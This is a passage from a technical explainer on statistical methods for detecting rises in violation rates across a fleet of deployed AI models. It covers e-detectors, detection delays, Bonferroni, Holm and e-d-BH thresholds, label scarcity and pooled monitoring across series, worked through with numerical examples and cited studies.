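The corresponding ARL is at least 7,300 days, or 20 years. The weighted e-process gives the same threshold if each of the year's 365 possible starting dates has a weight of 1/365, because the weighted total then reaches 20 when the SR statistic reaches 7,300.

A rough estimate of the detection delay is the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average daily gain in log evidence. The logarithm of 7,300 is about 8.9. For a test designed to find the actual rise, this gives:

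| New violation rate | Average daily gain in log evidence | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 3.9 | 2 to 3 days |
| 1.1% | 0.049 | About 180 days |

The second rise is a tenth the size of the first, but each day's data provides only about an eightieth as much evidence of it, because evidence grows roughly with the square of the change when changes are small.

These first-order estimates ignore day-to-day randomness. A formula from Shin and colleagues includes some of it and gives a worst-case average delay of no more than 3.9 days for the larger rise and 225 days for the smaller one. The SR statistic should detect the smaller rise sooner than either the first-order estimate or this upper bound suggests, because it combines evidence from many neighbouring starting dates. A standard continuous-time approximation gives roughly 110 days for that rise.

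Grading errors, by contrast, slow detection. The imperfect grader in the earlier example needed about 2.4 times as many conversations to find a small rise, which would extend the first-order estimate from 180 days to about 430. In that time, a deployment handling a million conversations a day would produce 430,000 extra violations. Without pooling, even a well-designed test can be too slow to detect small declines, and the higher thresholds needed for a fleet slow it further.

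### When the size of the change is unknown

All these delays assume that the operator has guessed the new rate correctly. A test designed for 1.1% still detects a rise to 2%, but in about 10 days instead of two or three. The opposite mistake is much worse. If the test is designed for 2% and the true rate is 1.1%, the log evidence falls by an average of 2.4 a day, so the test will probably never detect the rise.

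The usual solution is to run several tests and average their statistics. An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the threshold stays at 7,300. Suppose the operator gives equal weight to tests for 1.1% and 2%. In the worst case, one contributes nothing and the other must reach 14,600. This adds 0.7 to the required log evidence, which delays detection by about four hours for the larger rise and two weeks for the smaller. More tests can fill the gap between the two rates with little additional delay. Shin and colleagues warn that taking the largest statistic instead of the average generally does not produce an e-detector.

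The growing boundary given above can also be derived from an e-process by averaging. If the data follow a bell curve, the operator can average the likelihood ratios over every possible size of change, weighting the sizes by a bell curve centred on zero. This average reaches 20 exactly when the running total reaches the boundary. The 5.99 in the boundary's formula is twice the natural logarithm of 20.

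The normal rate is also uncertain. Suppose the operator believes it is 1% but it is really 1.05%, an error well within the uncertainty of a two-week baseline. Each day's ratio in the test for 1.1% then has an expected value of about 1.05, which compounds to more than 4 over 30 days, so the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

A safer test treats every rate up to an upper confidence limit as normal. For the two-week baseline, a 97.5% limit is about 1.17%. Testing for a rate of 2% against this limit takes three to four days instead of two to three, and the test would never detect a rise to 1.1%, because that rate now counts as normal. The operator also has to include in the error budget the 2.5% chance that the true baseline rate is above the limit.

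Daily counts may not follow the simple model either, for instance because some topics bring bursts of violations. Shin and colleagues' method can work when only the data's range is known. They applied it to the score differences of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no game's difference exceeded 80 points. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, it detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

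### Tracking the risk of a deployed model

Formal tests of this kind are still uncommon, and many organisations don't plan for monitoring at all. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment. The paper recommends separate tests for changes in the data and for declines in performance.

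A test for declines should ignore changes that do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, monitor a model's risk, which is its average loss on a chosen measure such as the error rate. Their method calculates an upper confidence limit for the risk before deployment and a lower limit for the average risk since. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance set by the operator. The lower limit comes from a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals that are all correct at once with a stated probability, so checking it repeatedly doesn't increase the chance of a false alarm. The method works for any loss with a known range.

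In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network to read handwritten digits and then altered the images. They tested for a 10% increase in errors and repeated each run 50 times. Of the three alterations, only moving the digits consistently triggered an alarm, although it looked the least serious to a person. In a second experiment, with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently reduced performance by more than the 5% tolerance.

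This method can be slow to detect a change because it tracks the average since deployment. Suppose an operator sets a tolerance of half a percentage point, and a deployment's violation rate rises from 1% to 2% after 200 normal days. Even with perfect data, the average would take another 200 days to exceed 1.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore also describe a version that starts a new test at every time step and raises an alarm when any of them does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, the ARL is at least 1/δ. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, apply another form of change detection to the same problem and show that the expected delay is shorter for larger increases in risk.

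### Late and scarce labels

Risk tracking requires correct answers, or labels, for at least some of the cases. If labels arrive late, the operator can process each batch when it comes in. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the wait for labels adds to the detection delay. Waiting for a complete batch is safer, because reviewers may confirm obvious violations first and make a partly labeled day look worse than it was.

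Some days may have no graded sample. In Ramdas's framework, the false-alarm budget can depend on the number of samples collected instead of days elapsed. A deployment graded only on weekdays has about 261 updates a year, so its threshold would be 261/0.05, or 5,220.

When human labels are scarce but automatic grades are plentiful, a monitor can combine them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts with the rate that an automatic grader finds in a large sample. It then adds a correction, the human rate minus the grader's rate, from a smaller sample that both people and the grader have labelled. Because each period brings new human labels, the estimate stays correct on average even if the grader's accuracy changes. This removes a major assumption behind the fixed correction for grading errors,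 which is that the grader's accuracy stays constant.

A weight controls how much the estimate relies on the grader, and the choice of weight matters when violations are rare. Suppose the grader from the earlier example labels 1,000 conversations a day and people check another 100. Human labels alone give a daily standard error of 1.0 percentage point. Relying fully on the grader raises this to 1.1 points because its false flags make the correction noisy. The best weight, about 0.43, lowers it to 0.78 points, as would about 60% more human labels. Zhang and colleagues adjust the weight during monitoring, using only past data so that the false-alarm guarantee still holds. In their tests, which included a language model with an automatic grader, the method was faster and more accurate than existing methods that used only human labels or no human labels.

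### Monitoring without labels

Some operators get no labels after deployment, or get them too late to be useful. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict where the deployed model will make large errors. They use labelled data from before deployment to choose a cut-off that separates likely large errors from the rest, then track the share of new cases above it. The second model doesn't need to predict the size of each error accurately as long as it usually ranks large errors above small ones.

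They compared the cut-off method with a simpler one that averages the predicted errors. Across thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, the cut-off method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The simpler method detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data, where the shifts came from real differences between states and years, the cut-off method detected 48% of harmful shifts and the simpler method detected 1%.

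The false-alarm guarantee assumes that cases wrongly marked as likely errors don't become more common after deployment. An operator can't check this assumption without labels. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of it in realistic settings. Zhang and colleagues consider such assumptions difficult to validate and argue that this is a reason to collect at least a few labels.

A more basic problem for AI safety is that the second model looks only at the inputs. If a provider replaces the main model while users keep asking the same questions, the inputs don't change, so the monitor detects nothing. Solozobov's substitute signals for card fraud had the same limitation. A monitor without labels can give early warning of unusual traffic, but it can't replace graded samples for detecting the effects of a model update.

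### Separating changes in traffic from changes in behaviour

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system that tries to adapt to harmless changes in the inputs and raise an alarm for other changes. The system is based on conformal test martingales. For each new case, software scores how poorly the model's prediction fits the true answer and ranks that score among scores from calibration data. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. An imaginary gambler bets that some ranks will be more common than others, and can gain on average only if something has changed. The gambler's wealth is an e-process, so raising an alarm when it reaches 100 times the starting amount keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%.

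An ordinary test of this kind reacts to any change that affects the scores, even an improvement. WATCH runs a second test on the inputs alone. When that test finds a shift, WATCH gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. If the main test still raises an alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far for the calibration data to represent them. An alarm from only the main test suggests that the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed.

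Prinster and colleagues compared the average number of observations that WATCH and Podkopaev and Ramdas's methods needed to detect a harmful change in that relation. They tested the methods on three datasets, first limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, and then giving all the methods the same ARL of 20,000 observations.

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% limit | Risk tracking, 1% limit | WATCH, common ARL | Risk tracking, common ARL |
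|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the 1% limit, WATCH detected changes more than three times as fast on every dataset. When both methods had the same ARL and the risk-tracking version updated after each observation, WATCH was clearly faster only on the superconductor data. Much of the gap under the 1% limit therefore seems to come from comparing WATCH with a test that has no restarts. WATCH does need much less computing time, because its computing time grows in proportion to the number of observations, while the risk-tracking version's grows with the square of that number. The weighting made little difference to detection speed, and its main benefit was fewer unnecessary alarms.

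Adapting to the inputs could hide a safety problem. If more users start asking for help with dangerous tasks, the violation rate can rise even though the model responds to each kind of request as before. WATCH might treat this as an ordinary shift in traffic, but users would still receive more harmful answers. An organisation that uses such a method should also keep testing the raw violation rate.

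### Shorter tests for audits and agents

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics over much shorter periods, to audits in which a person chooses each test case after seeing the previous results. These audits test the hypothesis that the system meets a required pass rate in every sufficiently large group of cases. Suppose the required rate is 90% and the auditor suspects that the rate in one group is only 60%. Each failure in that group multiplies the evidence by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and each pass multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds. Three failures in a row raise it from 1 to 64, above the threshold of 20 for a 5% test. The paper's procedures sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. An auditor who finds no failures has weaker grounds for a conclusion, because a poor search can miss a fault.

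*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) tests a single run of an AI agent, which carries out a task through a series of actions. Another model scores the run after each action. The software estimates how much more likely those scores would be in a failed run than in a successful one, and stops the run when this ratio gets too high. Because the ratio is an estimate, the usual e-process threshold may be unreliable, so the software sets the threshold from the highest ratios reached in past successful runs. It needs at least 59 such runs for a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence. On one of six datasets, stopping runs early preserved up to 90% of an agent's original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens, the units of text that a model processes. An operator could also record the share of runs stopped each day and monitor it as a series.

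## Setting thresholds for the whole set of series

A threshold of 7,300 limits one deployment's chance of a false alarm during a year to 5%. If all 40 deployments use it and fluctuate independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in the fleet can be as high as 87%. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey, notes that fixing the ARL of each series separately roughly fixes the average number of false alarms across the set. For these 40 deployments, that average is at most two a year (40 × 365/7,300). An organisation that wants fewer has to raise the thresholds by an amount that depends on which error it wants to limit and for how long.

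### Dividing the error budget

The Bonferroni correction divides the error budget by the number of series. Each of the 40 deployments gets a 0.05/40, or 0.125%, chance of a false alarm during the year, which gives a threshold of

b = 365/0.00125 = 292,000.

The correction works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This is true however the series depend on each other, which matters for deployments that share a model, a filter or a grader. But strong dependence makes the correction stricter than necessary. If all 40 series always moved together, they would all produce false alarms at the same time, and the FWER would be at most 0.125%.

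Detection delay depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so raising the threshold 40-fold lengthens delays by only about 40% on the first-order estimate. The log evidence required for an alarm rises by ln 40, or about 3.7, from 8.9 to 12.6. A doubling of the violation rate then takes 3.2 days to detect instead of 2.3, and a rise to 1.1% takes about 260 days instead of 180. For the smaller rise, the closer approximation increases from 110 days to about 185, so the correction adds about 75 days on either estimate. A fleet of 400 deployments would add only another 47 days.

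The shares don't have to be equal, as long as the organisation fixes them before it sees the data. Suppose ten of the deployments give medical advice and the organisation reserves half the budget for them. Their threshold falls to 146,000, and the threshold for the other 30 rises to 438,000. The organisation then detects a rise to 1.1% about two weeks sooner in the medical deployments and eight days later in the others.

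The Šidák correction uses the exact formula for independent events and gives each series a slightly larger share. Each deployment gets 1 − 0.95^(1/40), or 0.128%, and the threshold falls to about 285,000. This shortens a 260-day delay by half a day, and it relies on the deployments being independent, which is unlikely when they run the same model. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (Tian and Ramdas, 2021) also found that Šidák's method gained very little in a related problem, where new hypotheses keep arriving and an analyst tests each one once.

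Tian and Ramdas gained much more power with rules that spend less of the budget on hypotheses that look false. These rules need the tests to be independent, or dependent only on others close in time. Jankovic, Fischer and Brannath (2025), in *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics*, show how they can fail when two results are positively correlated. A suspicious first result then makes a suspicious second one more likely, even if nothing has changed. A rule that saves budget after suspicious results therefore sets its most lenient threshold just when a false alarm is most likely.

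The 5% error budget must also cover errors in the baselines. The safer test for one deployment treated every rate up to a 97.5% upper confidence limit as normal. Among 40 such limits, one on average will be too low. To keep the chance that any of them is too low at 2.5%, each deployment needs a limit with about 99.94% confidence. For a two-week baseline, this raises the limit from 1.17% to 1.27%. If the other half of the budget goes to the alarms, the threshold is 584,000, and a doubled violation rate takes about a week to detect. A longer baseline would shorten that time somewhat.

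### Relaxing the limit after each declaration

Bonferroni divides the budget by 40 even when some deployments have clearly changed. A series that has already changed can't produce a false declaration, so its share of the budget is wasted. Holm's procedure, published in 1979 for data that an analyst examines once, recovers some of that share. The analyst compares the strongest result with a limit meant for 40 series. If it passes, the analyst compares the next strongest with a limit for 39, and so on until a result fails.

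Bartroff and Lai extended this to continuous testing in 2010. Each series has a list of thresholds in descending order. A normal series has at most an α/40 chance of ever reaching the highest, an α/39 chance of ever reaching the next, and so on. *A Rejection Principle for Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling Familywise Error* (Bartroff and Song, 2013) gives a short proof that the FWER stays at or below α. Suppose 10 of the 40 series are bad and 30 are normal. Before the first false declaration, the operator can have declared at most the 10 bad series, so the current threshold is no lower than the eleventh on the list. Each of the 30 normal series has at most an α/30 chance of ever reaching that threshold, so the chance that any of them does is at most α. The proof only adds probabilities, so it holds under any dependence between the series.

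*Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling Type I and II Familywise Error* (Bartroff and Song, 2013) gives a second procedure, which adds lower limits at which the operator clears a series and stops testing it. This procedure also limits the chance of wrongly clearing any bad series. In one illustration with three series, the upper limits for log evidence are 1.93, 1.53 and 0.86. After seven observations the series have reached 2.03, 2.03 and 1.22. The operator can declare the third series bad even though it is below the highest limit, because the other two have already passed and it only has to reach 0.86.

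Bartroff and Song simulated the procedure on yes-or-no data with success rates of 40% or 60%. With five series of each kind, it needed an average of 550 observations in total. Holm's original procedure needed 1,240 for about the same power, and continuous testing with Bonferroni limits needed 587. Most of the saving over Holm's procedure came from testing continuously. The falling limits saved only about 6% compared with continuous Bonferroni, and this figure ranged from less than 1% to about 17% across all simulations with more than one series.

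These procedures assume that each series is either bad from the start or normal throughout. Lu, Chen and Li (2022), in *Optimal Parallel Sequential Change Detection under Generalized Performance Measures*, warn that such methods hardly extend to changes that can begin at any time. If an operator declares in March that a deployment has changed, and it changes in October, the Bartroff procedures count the March alarm as a correct detection, even though it was false.

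A model update does fit, because the operator knows when any change would have begun. Suppose the organisation tests all 40 deployments from the day of an update for a rise from 1% to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a rise in any deployment and a 20% chance of wrongly clearing any. Bartroff and Song's approximate formulas give a first upper limit of 6.7 and a first lower limit of −5.3. Log evidence grows by 3.9 a day after a doubling and falls by 3.1 a day otherwise, so the organisation can expect to settle a typical deployment in about two days, whether or not its rate has doubled. Continuous monitoring with no known starting date would take more than three days to find the same rise, and it never clears a deployment.

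### Endless monitoring and the first alarm

The threshold of 292,000 covers one year, but most organisations plan to monitor for longer. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that when monitoring never ends, any rule with a finite ARL has a worst-case FWER of one for an operator who reports at the first alarm.

To prove this, suppose no series ever changes. If the average wait for the first alarm (the ARL) is finite, an alarm is certain to come eventually, because any positive chance of waiting forever would make the average infinite. Every declaration made at that moment is false, so the probability of at least one false declaration is one, and so is the FDR. A longer ARL delays this error but, as long as the ARL is finite, doesn't make it less likely.

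This worst case assumes that nothing in the fleet ever changes, so the result doesn't mean that most alarms are false. With a threshold of 292,000, the fleet's average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 years. If real changes large enough to detect occur about once a year, at most about one alarm in 21 will be false. But the organisation doesn't know how often real changes occur, and no rule with a finite ARL can guarantee a low error rate at the first alarm for every possible frequency.

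Limiting errors on dates chosen in advance doesn't solve the problem either. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 unchanged series with Gandy and Lau's 2013 method, which limits the FDR to 5% on any such date. On each of three dates, about 5% of runs had a false declaration. But different runs had false declarations on different dates, and an operator who reported the first declaration would have made a false report within 400 observations in 91% of runs.

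A guarantee for fixed dates can still suit an organisation that publishes a quarterly report and takes no action in between. The operator can turn each e-detector into an e-value by dividing it by the number of days elapsed. On day 90, the Bonferroni threshold for the undivided e-detector is 90 × 40/0.05, or 72,000. Holm's method also works, because on a given date each series either has changed or hasn't. The largest e-detector must reach 72,000, the next 70,200, and so on down to 1,800 for the last.

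### What longer guarantees cost

The simplest way to resolve the conflict is to guarantee a limit on false alarms only over a fixed horizon. The threshold of 292,000 keeps the FWER at or below 5% for a year, and the operator can report at any time during that year. Each new year needs a new 5% budget, so the bound on the chance of a false alarm reaches 50% over ten years.

*Bootstrap-Calibrated Spectral Divergence Tests for Online Detection of Covariance Matrix Changes* (2026) uses a fixed horizon when testing for changes in how several variables move together. The method compares data windows of different lengths. It gives each length a share of the error budget and divides that share by the number of windows of that length in the planned period.

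Dividing a false-alarm budget among many tests can leave very little for each. If the organisation judged each deployment's daily count separately, it would run 14,600 tests a year and could allow each a false-alarm chance of only 3.4 in a million. The daily limit would rise to 28 violations, and a deployment whose rate had doubled would take about 20 days on average to reach it. An e-detector with a threshold of 292,000 detects the same doubling in about three days.

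If each of the 40 series has an e-process and a threshold of 40/0.05, or 800, the chance of ever making a false declaration across all the series is at most 5%, however long monitoring continues. In a fleet where nothing changes, the rule therefore has at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm, so its average run length (ARL) is infinite.

The permanent guarantee makes late changes harder to detect, because the e-process gives late starting dates very little weight. For example, if day j has weight 1/(j(j + 1)), a change on day 200 adds about 10.6 to the log evidence the alarm requires from that starting date. This brings the total to 17.3, compared with 12.6 for the constant threshold.

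Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise, error over patience (EOP). It is the largest value, over all changepoints and stopping times, of

error rate when monitoring stops ÷ expected monitoring time.

The error can be the FWER, the PFER or the FDR. An organisation that has an error budget q and expects to monitor for a time B sets the EOP limit at α = q/B. With a budget of 5% and 365 days of monitoring, α is 0.000137 a day, and the threshold for 40 series is 40/α, again 292,000.

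The threshold is the same as for the fixed horizon, but the guarantee extends to any stopping rule with an expected duration of at most a year, even if monitoring sometimes lasts longer. The error bound also shrinks as series change, because only unchanged series can be wrongly declared to have changed. If half the deployments had changed by the first day, the bound for the year would be 2.5%.

EOP doesn't remove the conflict, because its bound grows in proportion to the expected duration, from 5% for one year to 10% for two and 100% for 20. In an unchanged fleet, an operator who waits for the first alarm will wait at least 20 years on average, so the bound is at least 100% and gives that operator no guarantee. To keep the 5% guarantee, the operator has to stop or start a new budget after a year if no alarm has come.

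Waiting for more declarations before acting gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose at most two deployments change and the operator acts only when the list contains five. At least three of those five declarations must then be false, and under the Bonferroni threshold the average wait for that many false declarations is at least 60 years.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas show how to make the error bound grow with only the square root of the expected duration. Their method gives later starting dates less weight, though still much more than the e-process does. The table compares this method with the other two rules, all with a 5% bound for the first year. The delays are first-order estimates for a rise from 1.0% to 1.1%.

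| Rule | Bound on a false declaration within 10 years | Delay for a change on day 10 | Change on day 200 | Change on day 3,650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant threshold of 292,000 | 50% | 257 days | 257 days | 257 days |
| Square-root weights | 16% | 234 days | 265 days | 295 days |
| E-process with weights 1/(j(j + 1)) | 5% | 233 days | 353 days | 472 days |

The square-root rule seems a good choice for a fleet that will run for years, because it cuts the ten-year bound by two-thirds and adds little more than a month to the longest delay. The constant threshold is simpler, and it suits an organisation that will review its baselines and budget every year anyway.

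Another approach limits errors over a moving window. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett, 2026) defines a sequential FWER, the chance of at least one false alarm within a set number of days, whichever day the window starts. The paper sets the alarm threshold by simulation. The software generates many data sets with no change, runs the daily test on each for one window and records the most extreme result. For a 20% error rate, it picks the threshold that 20% of these extremes cross. Unlike Bonferroni, the simulation accounts for the large overlap in data between successive daily tests.

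For one variable, a 14-day window and a 20% target, the simulated limit gave a false alarm in 22% of runs, compared with 11% for Bonferroni and 31% for an uncorrected daily test at the 5% level. When the average shifted by one standard deviation at the start of the window, the simulated limit detected the shift in 57% of runs, Bonferroni in 45% and the uncorrected test in 64%.

The drawback is that the error limit applies to each window separately. If the limit is 5% for any 30 days, an unchanged fleet has roughly a 46% chance of a false alarm within a year. Martin and colleagues also designed the method to follow one patient at a time through smartphone data. To cover 40 deployments, an organisation would have to simulate the whole fleet, including the dependence among its series, and record the most extreme result across all of them, and the resulting limit would be no more reliable than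 the simulation.

### Two rules for naming the changed series

Dandapanthula and Ramdas turn EOP into two practical rules that both start with one e-detector per series. The first, e-d-Bonferroni, flags a series as changed when its e-detector reaches K/α, where K is the number of series. In the example, this threshold is again 292,000. The rule limits the PFER, and therefore also the FWER.

The other rule, e-d-BH, adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for controlling the FDR. The operator ranks the e-detectors from largest to smallest, finds the largest r for which the top r all reach K/(αr), and declares those r series. A series on its own must still reach 292,000, but the operator can declare ten series if all ten have reached 29,200, or all 40 if they have all reached 7,300.

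To see why this limits the FDR, suppose the operator declares N series. Each has an e-detector of at least K/(αN), so 1/N is at most α/K times that e-detector. Each false declaration adds 1/N to the false share, so the false share is at most α/K times the sum of the e-detectors of all unchanged series. There are at most K such e-detectors, and the expected value of each is at most the expected time elapsed. The FDR is therefore at most α times the expected monitoring time, which is 5% for a year.

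Neither rule requires the series to be independent, but each e-detector must remain valid when an operator can use all the series to decide when to stop. This condition fails if one series reveals another's future values. For example, a product's graded conversations might appear on one chart a day before they enter the chart for its region. An operator watching both would know the regional chart's next value and could stop just before it falls.

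The two rules differed clearly in the simulation of 100 series, where the changed series shifted by half a standard deviation. The table shows each rule's delay, which is the average number of observations after the change until 80% of the changed series were declared at the same time.

| Rule | Threshold | Runs with a false declaration when nothing changed | Delay with 10 changed series | Delay with 50 changed series |
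|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected charts | 8,000 | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 800,000 | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| e-d-BH | 800,000/r | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |

When nothing has changed, several series rarely have strong evidence at once, so e-d-BH almost always uses the same threshold as e-d-Bonferroni and makes false declarations equally often. When 50 series have changed and 40 of them have strong evidence, the e-d-BH threshold falls to 20,000, which is why e-d-BH took only nine observations longer than the uncorrected charts.

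With 50 changed series, e-d-BH raised its first alarm after about 29 observations and e-d-Bonferroni after about 30, but e-d-BH then identified more of the changed series sooner. After 50 observations, it had identified about 40% of them, compared with about 13% for e-d-Bonferroni.

e-d-BH's advantage also held for correlated series with frequent outliers, and for counts that depended on the previous count, which are closer to daily violation totals. When half the count series changed, e-d-BH identified a nearly constant share of the changed series as the total number of series grew from 20 to 500, while e-d-Bonferroni's share fell. These simulations used known baselines, so they give little evidence of how either rule performs when the baselines are wrong.

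The extra speed comes with a weaker guarantee on individual false declarations. If nine deployments have changed, the guaranteed average wait for the first false declaration falls from 20 years to two under e-d-BH, but stays at 20 years under e-d-Bonferroni.

The FDR guarantee also applies only to the current list. If an operator keeps old declarations after their evidence has faded, the share of false ones may exceed the limit. With e-d-Bonferroni, the 5% limit for a fixed year holds however long the operator keeps declarations, because the bound from Ramdas covers each series' chance of ever reaching 292,000 during that year.

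For the small fleet-wide rise, where all 40 violation rates increase to 1.1%, e-d-BH removes most of the delay that the correction adds. The threshold for declaring all 40 together is 7,300, the same as for a single deployment. But the first-order delay is still about 180 days, because each series has to reach that threshold on its own evidence.

### When to limit the FWER and when the FDR

Automatic rollbacks and warnings to a regulator about a named product need a limit on the FWER, because even one false alarm does serious harm. A limit on the FDR is usually enough for a list of deployments to investigate. One unnecessary investigation in 20 does little harm, while taking longer to identify the other 19 deployments leaves their users exposed to real safety problems in the meantime.

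When a shared part fails, controlling only the FDR makes it easier to declare unrelated series by mistake. Suppose the organisation monitors 200 regional series and a faulty filter pushes 30 of them far over the limit. Under e-d-BH, any other series now needs only 1/31 of the evidence that a single declaration would require. A medical assistant that doesn't use the filter could be declared over the limit by chance, and the FDR could still be low, because one false declaration in 31 is only 3%. Putting unrelated deployments in separate families, each with its own budget, prevents this.

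Dependence between series can also weaken FDR guarantees that don't use e-values. *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (Bartroff and Song, 2013) extends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to continuous testing and limits both the FDR and the expected share of cleared series that are bad. These limits hold for independent series. Under arbitrary dependence, they grow by a factor that increases with the logarithm of the number of series. For 40 series the factor is about 4.3, so a nominal 5% limit could become 21%. The limits for e-d-BH hold without this factor.

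An organisation can use both kinds of limit at once, because e-d-Bonferroni and e-d-BH work from the same e-detectors. At the same α, every series that e-d-Bonferroni declares is also on the e-d-BH list. The organisation can send the e-d-BH list to investigators and reserve automatic action for series whose e-detectors reach 292,000.

A rule that never raises an alarm has an FWER of zero, so limiting false alarms doesn't ensure that a scheme finds anything. Lu and colleagues measure the opposite error, the probability that at least one changed series is still undeclared. Calculating it requires an assumption about how often changes occur. If each of 40 undeclared deployments has a 1% probability of having changed, independently of the others, the probability that at least one has is 33%. Bringing this below 5% would mean declaring 35 of the 40. They also define a looser measure that allows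 a set number of misses. If it allows two, the measure for the 40 deployments is the probability that three or more have changed, which is less than 1%.

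## Pooling evidence to detect a shared decline

The rules for identifying which series have changed flag nothing until the data from at least one deployment provide strong evidence on their own. When every violation rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, that can take most of a year, even though the fleet's total shows the rise within about a week. Joint monitoring detects such a rise sooner by combining all the series to reach a single conclusion. It helps most when many series change in the same direction at about the same time, and each change is small compared with the noise in that series. When a single deployment fails badly, the other 39 add only noise, and testing each deployment separately usually finds the failure sooner.

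The size of the gain depends on how the method combines the series. Some methods use only the most extreme series, while others add up weak evidence from all of them.

### The largest of 40 running totals

Groen and colleagues extended the growing boundary of Chu, White and Stinchcombe from one series to many. For each series, a model fitted to the data so far predicts the next observation, and the software records the prediction error. The software then whitens the errors, which gives them equal variance and removes the correlation between them. To do this, it estimates the errors' covariance matrix (how they vary together) from the baseline and multiplies each day's list of errors by the inverse square root of that matrix. It keeps a running total of each whitened error and raises an alarm when the largest total, in either direction, crosses the boundary.

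With a long baseline, the whitened totals behave like independent random walks. If each has a chance f of ever crossing the boundary when nothing has changed, the chance that at least one of p totals crosses it is

1 − (1 − f)^p.

This is the calculation behind the Šidák correction, so a 5% limit for 40 series again requires f = 0.128%. This raises the constant 5.99 in the boundary's formula to 13.3. If the deployments are uncorrelated, one of them must have 79 more violations than expected, instead of 56, to trigger an alarm after 30 days of monitoring.

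Whitening needs a lot of data because the covariance matrix for 40 deployments contains 820 different numbers. A matrix estimated from a two-week baseline of daily counts has no inverse. The baseline needs at least 40 days for the calculation to be possible, and several times that for it to be reliable. Whitening can also weaken the signal the operator is looking for, because it treats movement common to all series as noise. If every pair of deployments has a correlation of 0.1, whitening shrinks a uniform rise by a factor of about 2.2.

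Each whitened total combines several series, so a crossing raises a global alarm without identifying a particular deployment.

*Sequential change point detection in high dimensional time series* (Gösmann, Stoehr and colleagues, 2022) presents a later method that avoids whitening. The method scales each series by its own long-run variability, searches every possible changepoint and takes the largest result. It allows for dependence between series and over time, and limits the chance of a false alarm up to a planned end date. Because the approximations behind it improve only slowly as the data grow, the paper also offers a bootstrap, which sets the threshold by simulation.

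### Where the maximum gains and where it loses

Groen and colleagues simulated series that fluctuate around a constant mean, then changed the mean in some of them at the same moment. They drew the size of each change at random, with an average of one standard deviation. They also tried an average detector, which replaces the largest absolute total with the mean of all the absolute totals.

The table shows how often each method detected a break in one setting, with 20 series, 75 baseline observations and 25 monitoring observations. The break came a quarter of the way through monitoring.

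| Share of series that broke | One broken series tested alone | Maximum detector | Average detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 38% | 28% |
| 20% | 43% | 62% | 56% |
| 40% | 43% | 86% | 90% |
| 100% | 42% | 100% | 100% |

The maximum detector did worse than the single test when only two of the 20 series broke, but better when four (20%) did. It also did better with 20% of series broken in most of the other settings. The probability of detection rose from about 0.4 to 1.0 only when all 20 series broke, and the average delay then fell by almost half, or by a third when the series had correlated errors. Breaks late in the monitoring period remained hard to find. When all 20 series broke three-quarters of the way through, the maximum detector found a break in only 28% of runs, compared with 10% for the single test.

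The average detector was slightly better than the maximum detector when many series broke and clearly worse when few did, so Groen and colleagues consider the maximum more robust. In a 2010 version of the paper, they report that both detectors still improve on the single test when the series share a common source of noise or break on different dates, if enough of them break.

Short baselines reduced the benefit. With 40 series, 20% of which broke, and 50 observations each for the baseline and monitoring, the maximum detector found 52% of breaks and the single test found 61%. With 75 baseline observations and only 25 for monitoring, the maximum detector found 72% and the single test found 40%. This is probably because 50 observations are barely enough to estimate the covariance matrix of 40 series.

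The simulations don't show that joint monitoring beats corrected separate tests, because they compare it with testing one series alone. An organisation with 40 deployments would test all 40 with corrected limits, which is almost exactly what the maximum detector does after whitening.

The random sizes of the breaks also favour the maximum. When 20 series break by different amounts, one will probably have moved by nearly three standard deviations, and the detector needs to find only that one. In the fleet-wide rise to 1.1%, every deployment moves by only a third of a standard deviation. The maximum gives the operator 40 chances that a deployment will cross the threshold by luck, but it does not combine the deployments' weak evidence.

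### Seventy-seven British price series

Groen and colleagues studied UK retail price inflation using monthly data on 77 components from 1992, and began monitoring in September 2001. Before testing, they filtered each series with a model that predicts each month's inflation from the previous month's, so that ordinary persistence wouldn't look like a break.

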